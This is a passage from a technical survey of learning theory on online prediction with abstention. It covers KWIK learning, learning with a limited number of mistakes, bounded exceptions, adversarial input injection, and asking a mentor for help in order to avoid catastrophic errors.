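According to the entry, the obstacle is that KWIK-learnability is hard to show for anything richer than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. The set has to be small because the bound on the number of questions grows quickly with the number of experts. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the bound of Li and colleagues for noisy labels is about 76,000 questions for 100 experts and about 1.7 billion for a million, ignoring constants. The ordinary regret bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of experts, so it can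 handle far larger classes, but it permits errors.

The proposal also needs at least one expert whose predictions are good throughout. If all the remaining experts confidently agree on a wrong answer, the learner gives that answer without asking the human. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) call the need for an error-free hypothesis a major limitation of the standard framework and study a version that permits some approximation error.

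## Allowing a few mistakes when no hypothesis is exactly right

A KWIK learner may have to abstain a billion times to avoid one mistake, so allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues let the user set a limit of k mistakes in advance and ask how few abstentions the learner needs. As in KWIK, an adversary chooses the inputs, and the class contains a correct hypothesis. But the learner sees the correct label on every round, whether or not it abstained. With k = 0, the problem is KWIK learning with two labels. If there are N hypotheses and k is at least log₂ N, the learner can predict by majority vote and never abstain.

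### The egg-dropping puzzle

Between these extremes, the problem closely resembles a well-known puzzle. Someone has two eggs and wants to find the highest floor of an n-floor building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, they would have to try the floors one by one from the bottom. With two, they can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to search the floors they just skipped. This takes about √(2n) drops.

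A mistake is like a broken egg in the egg-drop puzzle. The learner is allowed only a limited number, but each one eliminates most of the remaining hypotheses, because the learner predicted with the majority and the majority was wrong. An abstention is like a drop that the egg survives, and it may rule out only a few hypotheses. A learner with k mistakes left corresponds to a person with k + 1 eggs, because a learner with no mistakes left can eliminate hypotheses one at a time by abstaining, just as a person with one egg can test floors one at a time.

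The simplest algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues follows the majority of the version space if the minority is small and abstains otherwise. For k = 1, the cutoff is √N. Each abstention before the first mistake eliminates more than √N hypotheses, so there are at most √N of them. The mistake leaves at most √N hypotheses, and ordinary enumeration finishes with fewer than √N further abstentions. The total is at most 2√N, or about 63 for 1,000 hypotheses, compared with 999 when no mistakes are allowed. For general k, the first cutoff is N^(k/(k+1)), and repeating the argument after each mistake gives a limit of

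(k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. For k = 2 and N = 1,000, this is 30.

Lowering the cutoff after each abstention gives a better result. For the 1,000 dose thresholds and k = 1, the worst case is exactly 44 rounds on which the learner either errs or abstains. An adversary can force this many by starting with a dose of 44.5 mg, for which the 44 lowest thresholds predict improvement and the other 956 predict none. If the learner sides with the majority, the patient improves, and the learner may need 43 abstentions to tell the remaining 44 thresholds apart. If the learner abstains, the patient doesn't improve, and the adversary picks a dose that separates the next 43 thresholds from the rest, then the next 42, and so on. This takes 44 + 43 + … + 1 = 990 thresholds, plus one left at the end. Forcing 45 rounds would take 1,036 thresholds.

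Zhang and Chaudhuri prove the exact answer for any number N of thresholds. It is the largest m for which

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, k+1) ≤ N,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of m. For 1,000 thresholds, this gives 999 rounds for k = 0, 44 for k = 1, 18 for k = 2 and 12 for k = 3. Most of the benefit comes from the first two mistakes. From k = 7 onwards the total is 9, the same as the number of mistakes that a learner without the option to abstain makes in the worst case.

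### The extended Littlestone dimension

For other classes, the number of hypotheses can be a poor measure of difficulty. For example, if each hypothesis gives label 1 to only one input, a learner that may make one mistake never needs to abstain, however many hypotheses the class contains. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore extend the Littlestone dimension to learners that can abstain.

As before, a binary tree describes the adversary's strategy, and the adversary contradicts every prediction. Each branching point now also specifies which label the adversary announces if the learner abstains. The extended Littlestone dimension E(V, k) of a set V of hypotheses is the largest m for which some tree forces every learner that makes at most k mistakes to err or abstain in at least m rounds.

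This number also has a recursive definition for finite classes. Write V[x, y] for the hypotheses in V that give input x the label y. If V has only one hypothesis, E(V, k) is 0. Otherwise, for k ≥ 1,

E(V, k) = 1 + max min( E(V[x, y], k), E(V[x, 1−y], k−1) ),

where the maximum is over all inputs x in the disagreement region and both labels y. The adversary announces y if the learner abstains, which leaves V[x, y] and the full allowance of k mistakes. If the learner predicts y, the adversary announces 1 − y, which leaves the other hypotheses and an allowance of k − 1. The learner picks whichever is better for it, so the formula takes the minimum. For k = 0 the learner can only abstain, and the second term disappears.

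The optimal algorithm, which Zhang and Chaudhuri call SOA.DK, predicts whenever the version space is unanimous. If it isn't and the learner has no mistakes left, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it compares the worst outcomes of three actions:

- Predicting 0 could leave E(V[x, 1], k−1) further rounds.
- Predicting 1 could leave E(V[x, 0], k−1).
- Abstaining could leave the larger of E(V[x, 0], k) and E(V[x, 1], k).

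The learner takes the action with the smallest number. If E(V, k) = m, that number is at most m − 1. Otherwise both versions of the problem with k − 1 mistakes would have dimension at least m, and so would at least one version with k mistakes. The adversary could then combine them into a tree that forces m + 1 rounds, which contradicts the definition of m. Every mistake or abstention therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, so the total number of mistakes and abstentions never exceeds E(H, k) for the original class H. No deterministic learner that makes at most k mistakes can guarantee a lower total.

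The result also covers infinite classes, but their dimension can be infinite. For example, thresholds at arbitrary real numbers have infinite dimension for every k.

### Faster algorithms for two classes

Tracking a whole version space can take far too long, so Sayedi and colleagues also design fast algorithms for two common classes. One is monotone disjunctions, which label a message as spam if it has at least one feature from a list. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible lists. Their algorithm sorts the features into those known to be on the list, those known not to be, and those not yet settled.

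A message is spam if it has a feature known to be on the list, and not spam if all its features are known to be off the list. Otherwise, the learner predicts spam if the message has at least two unsettled features and abstains if it has only one. When the prediction is wrong, none of those features can be on the list, so each mistake settles at least two features, while each abstention settles one. With n features and M mistakes, the learner therefore abstains at most n − 2M times. For 100 features, it might make 50 mistakes and no abstentions, or 20 mistakes and 60 abstentions. A learner that always predicts can make 100 mistakes, so if an abstention is less harmful than a mistake, the new algorithm does less total harm in the worst case. A more elaborate version makes at most n/3 mistakes and 3n/2 − 3M abstentions.

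The second class is linear classifiers, assuming every example lies at least some margin γ from the correct boundary. The learner randomly samples the remaining classifiers to estimate what share of them predict each label. Balsubramani bounds the number of abstentions at order R^(1/k) · log R, where R = (1 + √d/γ)^d and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, this is about 1,100 abstentions for k = 10 and 37,000 for k = 5, ignoring constants. The perceptron, a standard algorithm that never abstains, has a mistake bound of order 1/γ², or about 100 here.

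All these guarantees require a correct hypothesis. In the overdose example, once the learner has narrowed the threshold to about 400 mg, the first patient to get worse on 950 mg leaves the version space empty. Unlike a KWIK learner, this learner sees the patient's label, but the algorithms don't specify what to do next.

### A bounded number of exceptions

Zhang and Chaudhuri next suppose that the true rule differs from some hypothesis in the class on at most l inputs. The learner knows l, but not the hypothesis or the inputs on which it errs. This model counts inputs instead of rounds, but the same results apply if some hypothesis errs on at most l rounds, because adding the round number to each input makes every input new.

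The first result is negative. A learner that must make fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain forever, even if the class contains only one hypothesis. Suppose that this hypothesis is "the drug always helps" and that every patient receives a dose nobody has had before. The adversary uses a simple strategy:

- If the learner predicts improvement, the patient gets worse.
- If the learner predicts no improvement, the patient improves.
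- If the learner abstains, the patient improves.

The learner makes a mistake every time it predicts. The adversary creates an exception only when it contradicts a prediction of improvement, so after k mistakes it has created at most k exceptions. Since k is less than l, the adversary can still create another, so one more prediction would take the learner over its limit of k mistakes. The learner must then abstain on every later patient. In a million rounds, a learner limited to 4 mistakes when there may be 5 exceptions abstains at least 999,996 times.

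The abstentions are useless because each one reveals the label of a single dose, and the exceptions could be at any of the others. If the learner may make l mistakes instead of l − 1, it doesn't need to abstain for this class, because it makes at most l mistakes by always following the class's only hypothesis.

The argument relies on an unlimited supply of new inputs. With only 1,000 possible doses, memorization would again limit the abstentions to 1,000.

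Randomizing doesn't help either, although it was essential for low regret. Suppose a randomized learner must keep its expected number of mistakes to 4, with l = 5. The adversary contradicts the hypothesis only on rounds where the learner follows it with probability above 4/5. This can happen at most four times, since five such rounds would give more than 4 expected mistakes. On every other round, the hypothesis is right, and the learner has at least a one-in-five chance of either abstaining or making a mistake by predicting the opposite label. Nearly all of this probability must go to abstaining to keep expected mistakes within 4. Over a million rounds, the learner therefore abstains at least about 200,000 times on average.

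Infinite classes can require allowing even more mistakes. For example, the class of rules that give label 0 to at most d inputs and label 1 to all others has Littlestone dimension d. With l exceptions, up to l + d inputs can have label 0, and the learner can't anticipate any of them. By the same argument, a learner limited to fewer than l + d mistakes may have to abstain forever.

### How many abstentions are enough

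For a finite class of N hypotheses, an allowance of k ≥ l mistakes is always enough to keep the number of abstentions finite. The learner runs SOA.DK on an enlarged class, which contains every rule that differs from one of the N hypotheses on at most l inputs. One of these rules is correct, so the enlarged problem is realizable. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most

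e(k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1−l)).

The proof counts label patterns. To force m rounds on a learner with k mistakes, an adversary needs a tree with at least 1 + m + … + C(m, k+1) different sequences of labels that some rule in the class fits. This is the same count that gave the exact answer for thresholds. To produce a sequence of m labels from the enlarged class, one picks a hypothesis and up to l rounds on which to reverse it, so there are at most

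N · (1 + m + … + C(m, l))

sequences. For k ≥ l, the number of sequences the adversary needs grows like m^(k+1), while the number available grows only like m^l, so m can't be arbitrarily large. For k < l, the number available is always at least the number needed, so the inequality gives no limit on m.

With 1,000 hypotheses and 5 exceptions, the formula gives about 16,300 rounds of mistakes or abstentions for k = 5, about 600 for k = 6 and about 217 for k = 7. These figures are somewhat loose because the formula simplifies an inequality that, used directly, gives about 6,000 for k = 5 and 74 for k = 7. Under the same assumption, the weighted vote without abstentions guarantees at most about 20 expected errors. Abstaining can therefore reduce the errors to 7, with up to about 70 abstentions, but in general no number of abstentions can reduce them below 5.

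For an infinite class with Littlestone dimension d, the corresponding limit is (k + 1) · e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−d)), which holds for k ≥ l + d. With l = 5 and d = 2, the limit is about 71 million for k = 7 and 560 for k = 15, so in practice the learner must be allowed many more mistakes than the minimum of l + d.

### When the number of exceptions is unknown or keeps growing

These results require the user to choose k and l before learning starts. If l is too low, the labels may eventually contradict every rule in the enlarged class, and the guarantee fails. If l is too high, the guarantee still holds, but the user may have to allow more mistakes than necessary. For example, if l is 100 when there are only 5 exceptions, the user has to accept up to 100 mistakes to get a finite limit on abstentions. If l could be any number, no fixed k is enough, because there might be k + 1 exceptions.

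Something similar happens when a learner has to find the m best of several options from noisy samples of their rewards. If the average rewards are a linear function of known features, a sample of one option also gives information about the others. *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (2021) considers rewards that deviate from this linear rule. Without an upper bound on the deviation, knowing that the rule holds approximately is no better than knowing nothing about how the rewards are related.

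That learner has to stop sampling and commit to an answer. A learner that goes on predicting can revise its estimate of l, for example by starting with l = 1 and doubling it whenever the labels contradict every rule in the enlarged class. Suppose that at each stage it allows two more mistakes than its current estimate of l. With 1,000 hypotheses and 5 true exceptions, its estimate would reach at most 8. Adding up the limits for the four stages gives at most 26 mistakes, and about 740 mistakes and abstentions in all. The total is finite, but the learner can't determine whether its current estimate is the last, so it can't guarantee any particular limit in advance.

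If exceptions keep occurring, even this weaker guarantee fails. In the overdose example, if no two patients receive the same dose, 1% of all patients are exceptions to the threshold at 400 mg. To keep abstentions finite, the learner must be allowed at least that many mistakes, so the guarantee is no better than a regret bound.

The model also treats exceptions as unrelated. A patient who gets worse on 950 mg counts as one exception, and the enlarged class still contains rules that predict improvement on 951 mg. Only a class with upper dose limits would let the learner generalize from one overdose to others.

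### Regression with an imperfect class

When the learner predicts numbers, the best hypothesis may be slightly wrong on every input, so it is more useful to limit the size of the errors than the number of exceptions. Szita and Szepesvári do this in their agnostic version of KWIK, which allows the class a nonzero approximation error D, meaning that some hypothesis in the class always predicts within D of the true value. The original KWIK model is the case D = 0, where the learner can be as accurate as the user wishes.

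When D is above zero, the learner can't always be accurate to within D, even though one of its hypotheses is. For example, D could be 1 and the class could contain two hypotheses, one predicting that a drug's effect is always 0 and the other that it is always 2. Whenever the learner abstains, the adversary reports an effect of exactly 1, which is within D of both predictions. If the learner predicts 1 or more for a new patient, the true effect could be −1, and if it predicts less than 1, the true effect could be 3. Either way the error is at least 2, so a learner that guarantees errors smaller than 2D must abstain on every new patient.

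For any finite class, a learner can predict within 2D of the truth if it knows D and sees the exact value whenever it abstains. It discards a hypothesis when an observed value differs from its prediction by more than D. The learner abstains when the remaining predictions span more than 2D, and otherwise predicts the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. This midpoint is within D of the best hypothesis's prediction, which is within D of the truth. Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, because an observed value can't be within D of two predictions more than 2D apart. The learner therefore abstains at most N − 1 times, as in the original model.

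Infinite classes are harder. Szita and Szepesvári find that agnostic learning can be substantially slower than standard KWIK learning, even for simple problems. Linear regression with a single feature shows one way this can happen. Let x be the dose as a fraction of the maximum, and suppose the hypotheses predict an effect of w · x for some w between −1 and 1. If one of them is exactly right, a single observation at any dose above zero determines w.

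Now suppose D = 0.01 and the adversary reports an effect of 0 every time the learner abstains. After an abstention at dose x, w could be anywhere between −D/x and D/x. At a higher dose x′, the true effect could be as large as D · (x′/x + 1) in either direction, which is more than 2D. To guarantee errors of at most 2D, the learner must therefore abstain whenever a dose above 0.01 exceeds all earlier ones. The adversary can raise the dose by a tiny amount each time, so the number of abstentions has no limit. If the user accepts errors of up to 3D, the learner needs to abstain only at doses above 0.02 that are more than twice the highest dose at which it has already abstained. This can happen at most six times before the dose reaches its maximum.

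The guarantee becomes less useful as D grows, and D depends on the worst input, however rare it is. Suppose the drug's effect is +1 at 500 mg and −1 at 950 mg. Any rule that makes the effect proportional to the dose is off by at least 1 at one of these doses, so D is at least 1. An accuracy of 2D then allows an error of 2, so a learner could predict the full benefit of +1 at the harmful 950 mg dose and still satisfy the guarantee.

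### Consequences for exploration

Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient KWIK learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm when no hypothesis in its class is exactly right, though errors in the model also affect the agent's plans.

In the road network example, suppose each path consists of ten roads and the learner's estimate for each road can be off by 0.1 because no hypothesis fits the costs exactly. The estimated cost of a path can then be off by 1. If the agent underestimates the cost of one path by 1 and overestimates the cost of the best path by 1, it may choose the first path even though it costs up to 2 more. In the standard model, more data would make these errors as small as we like, but here the agent may go on taking the worse path forever.

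*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for imperfect models that depends on low regret instead. Its method repeatedly fits a model to data, using any online learning algorithm whose average regret tends to zero. The resulting policy is close to optimal if some model in the class has low error on the training data and the agent has a good exploration distribution, meaning a source of data that covers the situations a good policy would encounter. A low training error is much easier to achieve than a small D, because a model can have one while being badly wrong about rare cases such as overdoses.

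## Abstaining when an adversary adds inputs to the data stream

Thresholds on a continuous scale are easy to learn from a random sample, but an adversary who chooses every input can make a learner err or abstain forever. Many data streams lie between these extremes. A clinic might see mostly ordinary patients, plus some referred by other doctors because their cases are confusing. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) proposed a model for such streams in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*.

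Clean inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. On any number of rounds, an adversary can replace the clean input with one of its own choice, but it must decide whether to do so before seeing the clean input. The learner predicts or abstains and then sees the label, which always comes from a correct hypothesis in the class, even if the adversary chose the input. The learner never finds out which inputs were clean.

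Mistakes count on every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs. If abstentions on injected inputs also counted, an adversary could choose every input and force a mistake or a counted abstention on every round. Under this scoring, the disagreement rule does as well on thresholds as it does on purely random data. It makes no mistakes and abstains on at most about 29 clean inputs, on average, in a million rounds. Injected inputs don't raise this bound, because their labels are correct and can only shrink the disagreement region.

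### A batch of unfamiliar test data

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) had already studied an offline version, the two-population problem that Kalai and Kanade later linked to reliable learning. The learner has n labelled training examples, such as lung scans from before 2019, and n unlabelled test inputs from anywhere, which might include scans of COVID patients. It is scored on its errors on the test inputs and its abstentions on inputs like those in training.

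The learner needs to see the whole test batch before it decides where to abstain. Otherwise, an adversary who finds a single input that the learner misclassifies can fill the test set with copies of it.

The algorithm Rejectron first finds a hypothesis h that fits every training example. It then looks for another hypothesis that agrees with h on every training example but differs from h on more than a share ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two differ and searches again using the remaining test inputs. This can happen at most 1/ε times. The correct hypothesis also agrees with h on the training examples, so once the search fails, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the test inputs that remain. The learner never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from the same distribution.

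With a VC dimension d of 10, n = 1 million examples of each kind and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem limits errors to about 6.8% and abstentions to about 3.4%. Both rates are of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, whereas ordinary learning from one distribution achieves d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square-root rate is unavoidable for some classes.

They also study the agnostic case, assuming that some hypothesis has an error rate of at most η on both the training and test distributions, and that the learner knows η. No learner can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, and Rejectron nearly matches this bound.

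A small example shows how the square root can arise. Let η be 1%, and suppose ten rare kinds of patient each make up 1% of the training data but 10% of the test data. All their training labels are 0. In the test data, one of the ten kinds always has label 1, but the learner can't tell which. The hypothesis that assigns label 1 only to this kind errs on 1% of the training data and none of the test data. A learner that predicts 0 for all ten kinds errs on 10% of the test data. Abstaining on one kind lowers the learner's expected error rate by one percentage point but raises its abstention rate on the original population by the same amount. The sum of the two rates therefore never falls below 10%, which is √η.

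The limit η also has to hold for the test data. Suppose the threshold at 400 mg errs on 1% of past patients but on half of the new patients, because that half take overdoses. The guarantee then allows an error rate of the same order as one half.

### When the learner knows the clean distribution

In the online model, the disagreement rule that works for thresholds can fail for intervals. Suppose each hypothesis predicts improvement between a lower and an upper dose, but the drug never helps. However many patients the learner has seen, a very narrow interval around the next patient's dose still fits all the data, so the rule abstains on every new dose. Predicting no improvement would be better, because a mistake would show the learner where the interval lies.

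Goel and colleagues build on this idea for a learner that knows the distribution of clean inputs but not their labels. A version space shatters a set of inputs if its hypotheses can label the set in every possible way. Let ρₖ be the probability that the current version space shatters k random clean inputs. Then ρ₁ is the probability that a clean input falls in the disagreement region.

When an input arrives, the learner computes what ρₖ would be after each of the two labels. If both labels would leave ρₖ at 60% or more of its current value, the learner abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave ρₖ larger, so a mistake lowers ρₖ by at least 40%. The learner starts with k equal to the VC dimension d and moves down to k − 1 once ρₖ has fallen to T^(−k), where T is the number of rounds.

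For thresholds, only ρ₁ matters. Suppose clean doses are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 mg and the disagreement region runs from 300 to 700 mg. If the next patient receives 400 mg, label 1 would leave the region from 300 to 400 mg, and label 0 would leave the region from 400 to 700 mg. The learner predicts 0, and if it is wrong, the region shrinks to a quarter of its size. Every mistake at least halves the region, so after 20 mistakes it contains less than a millionth of the clean inputs. The learner can then abstain throughout the region and expect to abstain on at most one clean input in a million rounds. The adversary can keep injecting doses there, but abstentions on injected doses don't count against the learner.

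For richer classes, ρₖ may stay large under both labels. The version space then shatters many sets of k inputs whichever label the new input x receives, so it also shatters the sets of k + 1 inputs formed by adding x to each. This is unlikely if x is a random clean input, because the learner has already made ρₖ₊₁ very small. The expected number of clean abstentions is therefore only about five at each level k. In total, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log T mistakes, and the expected number of clean abstentions is at most 6d. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 mistakes, ignoring constants, and 60 abstentions.

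The factor d² appears because the learner has a separate allowance of mistakes at each level. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues removed one factor of d, as Goel and colleagues had conjectured was possible. They combine all the levels into one weighted potential,

Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where the user chooses β. The learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of Θ, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more. Each mistake therefore lowers Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, because the correct hypothesis always survives. After M mistakes, 1 ≤ (3/4)^M (1 + β)^d, which gives

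M ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The proof bounds the abstentions by adding the two values that Θ could take after the next label. The sum is at most Θ plus an extra term for the shattered sets that remain shattered when the input x joins them. Adding x moves a set up one level, where the weight is β times as large, so for a random clean x the extra term averages at most Θ/β. The learner abstains only if this term exceeds Θ/2, which happens with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most 2T/β.

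For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = T, the learner makes at most about 480 mistakes and, in expectation, abstains on at most two clean inputs. The limit on mistakes holds in every run, however many inputs the adversary injects. With β = 1,000, the limits are about 240 mistakes and 2,000 expected abstentions on clean inputs. With β = 100 million, they are about 640 mistakes and 0.02 expected abstentions.

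Neither this learner nor the earlier one needs to see the label after it abstains, but both need to know the clean distribution in great detail. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) point out that the 2023 algorithm uses exact shattering probabilities. Estimating these directly would take T^{O(d)} samples, far more than the stream contains.

### When the learner doesn't know the distribution

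Without this knowledge, the number of mistakes and clean abstentions can be much larger, even if the VC dimension is 1. Edelman and Goel prove this with a class built on a tree. Each hypothesis labels the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf as 1 and all other nodes as 0.

For a million rounds, the tree has at least 1,000 levels, and every node above the leaves has at least 1,000 children. The adversary secretly picks a path and divides the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are random draws from 1,000 children of one node on the path, and exactly one of these children is also on the path. The next block uses the path's node one level further down. The adversary picks one block at random to be clean and injects the inputs in all the others.

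The learner can't tell from the data which block is clean, so each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the clean block and counting against the learner. Until the positive child appears, predicting 0 for a new child has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A learner that predicts 0 until then makes about 630 mistakes over the million rounds, while one that abstains on every new child makes about 430 clean abstentions on average. Edelman and Goel prove that every learner's expected total of mistakes and clean abstentions is at least of order √T. If the learner knew the clean distribution, it could abstain without penalty in the other 999 blocks and would make at most one mistake in the clean block.

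Goel and colleagues had already achieved the √T rate, up to logarithmic factors, for all classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Edelman and Goel add an algorithm for linear classifiers with two features, whose total is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm predicts only when small sets of past examples ensure that a mistake would be informative.

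They contrast this with a 2021 result by Avrim Blum and colleagues, in which an attacker adds correctly labelled training examples to cause an error on one chosen test input. Without abstentions, linear classifiers with two features are not robustly learnable under such attacks unless the inputs are some distance from the boundary. In the injection model, such an attack does little harm, because causing one error on a clean input adds only one to the learner's total, even if it takes thousands of injections, provided the learner abstains or predicts correctly on the injected inputs.

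*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, by Jialin Yu and Moïse Blanchard, also appeared in February 2026 and gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension d. The algorithm builds a learner from each of many sets of past examples, at least one of which contains only clean inputs, and combines the learners. Over T rounds, it makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs, up to logarithmic factors, for any α between 0 and 1/3. With α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds, before the factor d² in the abstentions.

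Blanchard and colleagues' November paper closes the gap between this algorithm and the lower bound. An adversary can distort the obvious estimate of ρ₁, which is the share of past inputs whose labels can't be determined from the other labels in the history. This would be a good estimate if all inputs were clean. But if the adversary injects a thousand copies of an example the learner has already seen, the other labels determine the label of every copy, so the estimate falls towards zero even though the learner has learned nothing new.

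Blanchard and colleagues use a weighted count of sets of inputs instead of shares. A set of k past inputs adds β^k to the total if those inputs could still have any combination of labels, given the labels of all the other inputs. They apply the same three-quarters rule to this total. Each round can multiply the total by up to 1 + β, so the limit on mistakes now grows in proportion to βT.

To bound the number of abstentions, they show that in any history, only about 2d/β inputs would make the learner abstain if they had come last. The clean inputs were equally likely to arrive in any order, so the i-th clean input is one of these with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing over all clean inputs gives at most on the order of (d/β) log T abstentions. Giving older inputs more weight removes the logarithm.

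The learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions for any α in [0, 1). A lower bound that uses d copies of the tree shows that no learner can improve on these rates in general. Balancing mistakes and abstentions gives a total of order √(dT), or about 3,200 for d = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants. With constants included, the bound on mistakes alone is about 21,500 at this setting, compared with 480 when the learner knows the distribution. The lower bound's constant is 1/1024, so for these numbers it rules out only totals below about 3.

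### Adversaries that react to the learner

The matching rates hold against an oblivious adversary, which decides in advance when to inject inputs and which ones to use. An adaptive adversary can react to the learner's outputs and to earlier clean inputs. The argument about the order of the clean inputs then fails, because a different order might have led the adversary to inject different inputs.

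The bounds for a known distribution also hold against adaptive adversaries, since these bounds only require each clean input to be a fresh random draw. The bounds for VC dimension 1, for rectangles and for linear classifiers with two features hold against adaptive adversaries too. The proofs for these three cases show that there are only a few clean inputs on which some choice of injections could make the learner abstain.

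For other classes, Blanchard and colleagues also require a finite reduction dimension, which limits how many different version spaces a small number of labelled examples can produce. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition. With p features, the algorithm makes on the order of T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T mistakes and p⁵T^(1−α) log⁵ T abstentions on clean inputs. For two features and a million rounds, p⁵ log⁵ T is already about 16 million, ignoring constants, so the bound is informative only for much longer streams. It remains open whether a learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary.

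### Random label flips

All these online bounds assume that some hypothesis in the class matches every label, including those of injected inputs. They don't apply to the overdose example, even if we treat doses above 900 mg as injected inputs, on which abstaining has no penalty, because no threshold fits both these patients and the ordinary ones.

Goel and colleagues left label noise as an open problem. Heinzler takes a first step by studying thresholds when the learner knows the clean distribution. A target threshold determines the labels, but each label flips independently with a fixed probability η below ½. The adversary may inject inputs only from regions where clean inputs can also occur, so it can't introduce a dose from a range that ordinary patients never receive.

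The learner abstains throughout the disagreement region, which it divides into three parts that are equally likely under the clean distribution. It waits until

M = 16 ln T / (1 − 2η)²

inputs have fallen in the middle part. It then discards every threshold whose error rate on these inputs exceeds the lowest one by more than (1 − 2η)/2. At least half of the M inputs lie on one side of the target threshold, so all the thresholds in the outer part on that side disagree with the target on at least half of the inputs. Discarding them removes a third of the region. This works wherever the adversary places its injections within the middle part, and injections elsewhere have no effect.

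Heinzler's theorem gives at most one expected mistake and on the order of log² T expected clean abstentions. It measures mistakes relative to the target threshold, not the noisy labels. Its formula subtracts the target's errors, including those on rounds where the learner abstains. The proof shows more clearly that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the learner never discards the target and every prediction it makes is the target's label.

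For a million rounds, Heinzler's formula gives a limit of about 20,000 clean abstentions at a noise rate of 1% and 60,000 at 25%, compared with 29 for noiseless thresholds. The proof also needs a small repair, because a threshold that disagrees with the target on barely half of the M inputs has an expected excess error almost equal to the cutoff, so the learner may fail to discard it. Halving the cutoff and doubling M fixes this. These changes raise the limit at 1% noise to about 35,000, but it still grows as log² T.

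The same method works if the noise rate varies between inputs but stays below some fixed limit under ½. Extending it to general hypothesis classes is harder. The usual way to compare hypotheses under noise relies on uniform convergence, which means that with enough independent examples, every hypothesis's error rate on the sample is close to its true error rate. Injected inputs aren't independent draws from the clean distribution, so uniform convergence no longer holds. Heinzler's algorithm avoids the problem by using the order of thresholds along a line, but most classes have no such order.

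The shattering method doesn't carry over directly either. Without noise, the learner can update its version space after every mistake, but with noise it has to collect a batch of labels first. Heinzler considers a learner that predicts inside the disagreement region and waits for M inputs in the middle part before it updates. An adversary could inject inputs only in the outer parts, so the learner would keep making mistakes without ever collecting the batch it needs to update.

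## Asking a mentor in order to avoid catastrophe

A learner that makes mistakes while it waits for more labels is acceptable only if those mistakes can be fixed. Even a mistake bound of 1 is too high if that one mistake kills a patient. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must make a sequence of decisions without a catastrophe and can ask a mentor what to do.

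### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action for that input and takes that action. For example, an agent with a doctor as its mentor might decide for each patient whether to give the prescribed dose of a drug or an alternative treatment. The input in this example is a single number, the dose, but in general it is a list of n numbers.

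The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y on input x avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product of its payoffs. If m(x) is the mentor's action on x, the agent's regret is

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where both products run over the same T inputs. The goal is a regret that tends to zero as T grows, with a number of queries that grows more slowly than T.

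This is much stricter than low average regret. If the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe in each round, the average shortfall is tiny, but the agent has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving a million rounds.

The agent never observes the payoffs. Plaut and colleagues argue that in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. All of the agent's information comes from its queries.

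### Local generalization

To act without asking, the agent has to draw conclusions from the mentor's answers about other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: for some constant L, and for all inputs x and x′ and every round t,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

On the left, the agent faces x and takes the mentor's action for either x or x′. If the two inputs are close, using the action for x′ does little harm.

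Suppose we measure doses as fractions of 1,000 mg, and the doctor gives the drug at 900 mg but not at 950 mg. With L = 1, wrongly giving it at 950 mg lowers the patient's chance of survival by at most 5 percentage points. If 950 mg were always fatal and the alternative always safe, L would have to be at least 20. The two treatments must be almost equally safe at the dose where the doctor switches from one to the other.

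Some assumption like this is necessary, because no agent can avoid all mistakes without asking very often. Suppose that any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, that doses are spread evenly, and that the doctor gives the drug only within one narrow interval. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, so an ordinary learner would find this class easy to learn from random examples.

Suppose also that the agent may ask 1,000 times in a million rounds, and that the doctor's interval is chosen at random from about 31,600 equal parts of the dose range. The agent's queries have only about a 3% chance of landing in that interval, and roughly 30 patients will have doses there. If the queries miss it and the agent gives the drug only in parts where it has asked, it fails the first of these patients. If it tries the drug in a part where it hasn't asked, it is almost certainly wrong. Its chance of survival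 is therefore about 3%. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with a sublinear number of queries, the worst-case regret tends to 1.

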